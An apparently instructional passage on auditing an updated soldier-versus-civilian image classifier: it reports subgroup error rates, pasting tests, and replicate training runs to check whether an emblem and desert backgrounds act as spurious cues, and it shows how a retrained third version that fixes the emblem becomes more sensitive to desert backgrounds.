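| Training data and change log | One photographer took all 200 pictures, and no civilian wears the emblem | Cues that the classifier uses although they do not predict the label |

Although the first row looks like a success, the auditors also group the new errors by what the civilians are wearing. The updated classifier newly mislabels as soldiers 12 of the 100 civilians with a round badge (12%) and 160 of the other 4,900 (about 3%). If badges made no difference, a group of 100 would have 12 or more such errors less than once in a thousand tests. But the auditors might have tried hats, glasses and backgrounds before badges, and with enough attempts some group will look unusual by chance. They therefore treat the result as a reason to test the emblem directly.

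The pasting test gives much stronger evidence. Pasting the emblem changes 12% of the new version's labels (with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points), while pasting the plain patch changes fewer than 1%. The old version hardly responds to either. The new classifier clearly uses the emblem, at least when someone pastes it flat onto a sleeve.

To find out whether the 200 pictures caused this, the auditors train 20 networks with them and 20 with 200 ordinary pictures of soldiers instead. The emblem changes 45 to 75 of the 500 labels in each network of the first group and at most 6 in any network of the second, so chance in training is not a plausible explanation.

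The search also pointed to desert sand, so the auditors put a desert background behind 500 civilians. The new version then labels 20 civilians "soldier" that it had labeled correctly with their original backgrounds, and the old version does the same to 18. The auditors report the emblem as a fault and the desert as a minor concern.

The developers respond by adding 200 pictures of civilians with round badges and emblems, all taken in cities, and retraining the classifier. In this third version, the pasted emblem changes only 5 labels. The desert background now changes 48, because the new pictures reduced the classifier's reliance on the emblem but included no civilians in a desert. If the auditors had repeated only the test that the second version failed, they would have approved the third.
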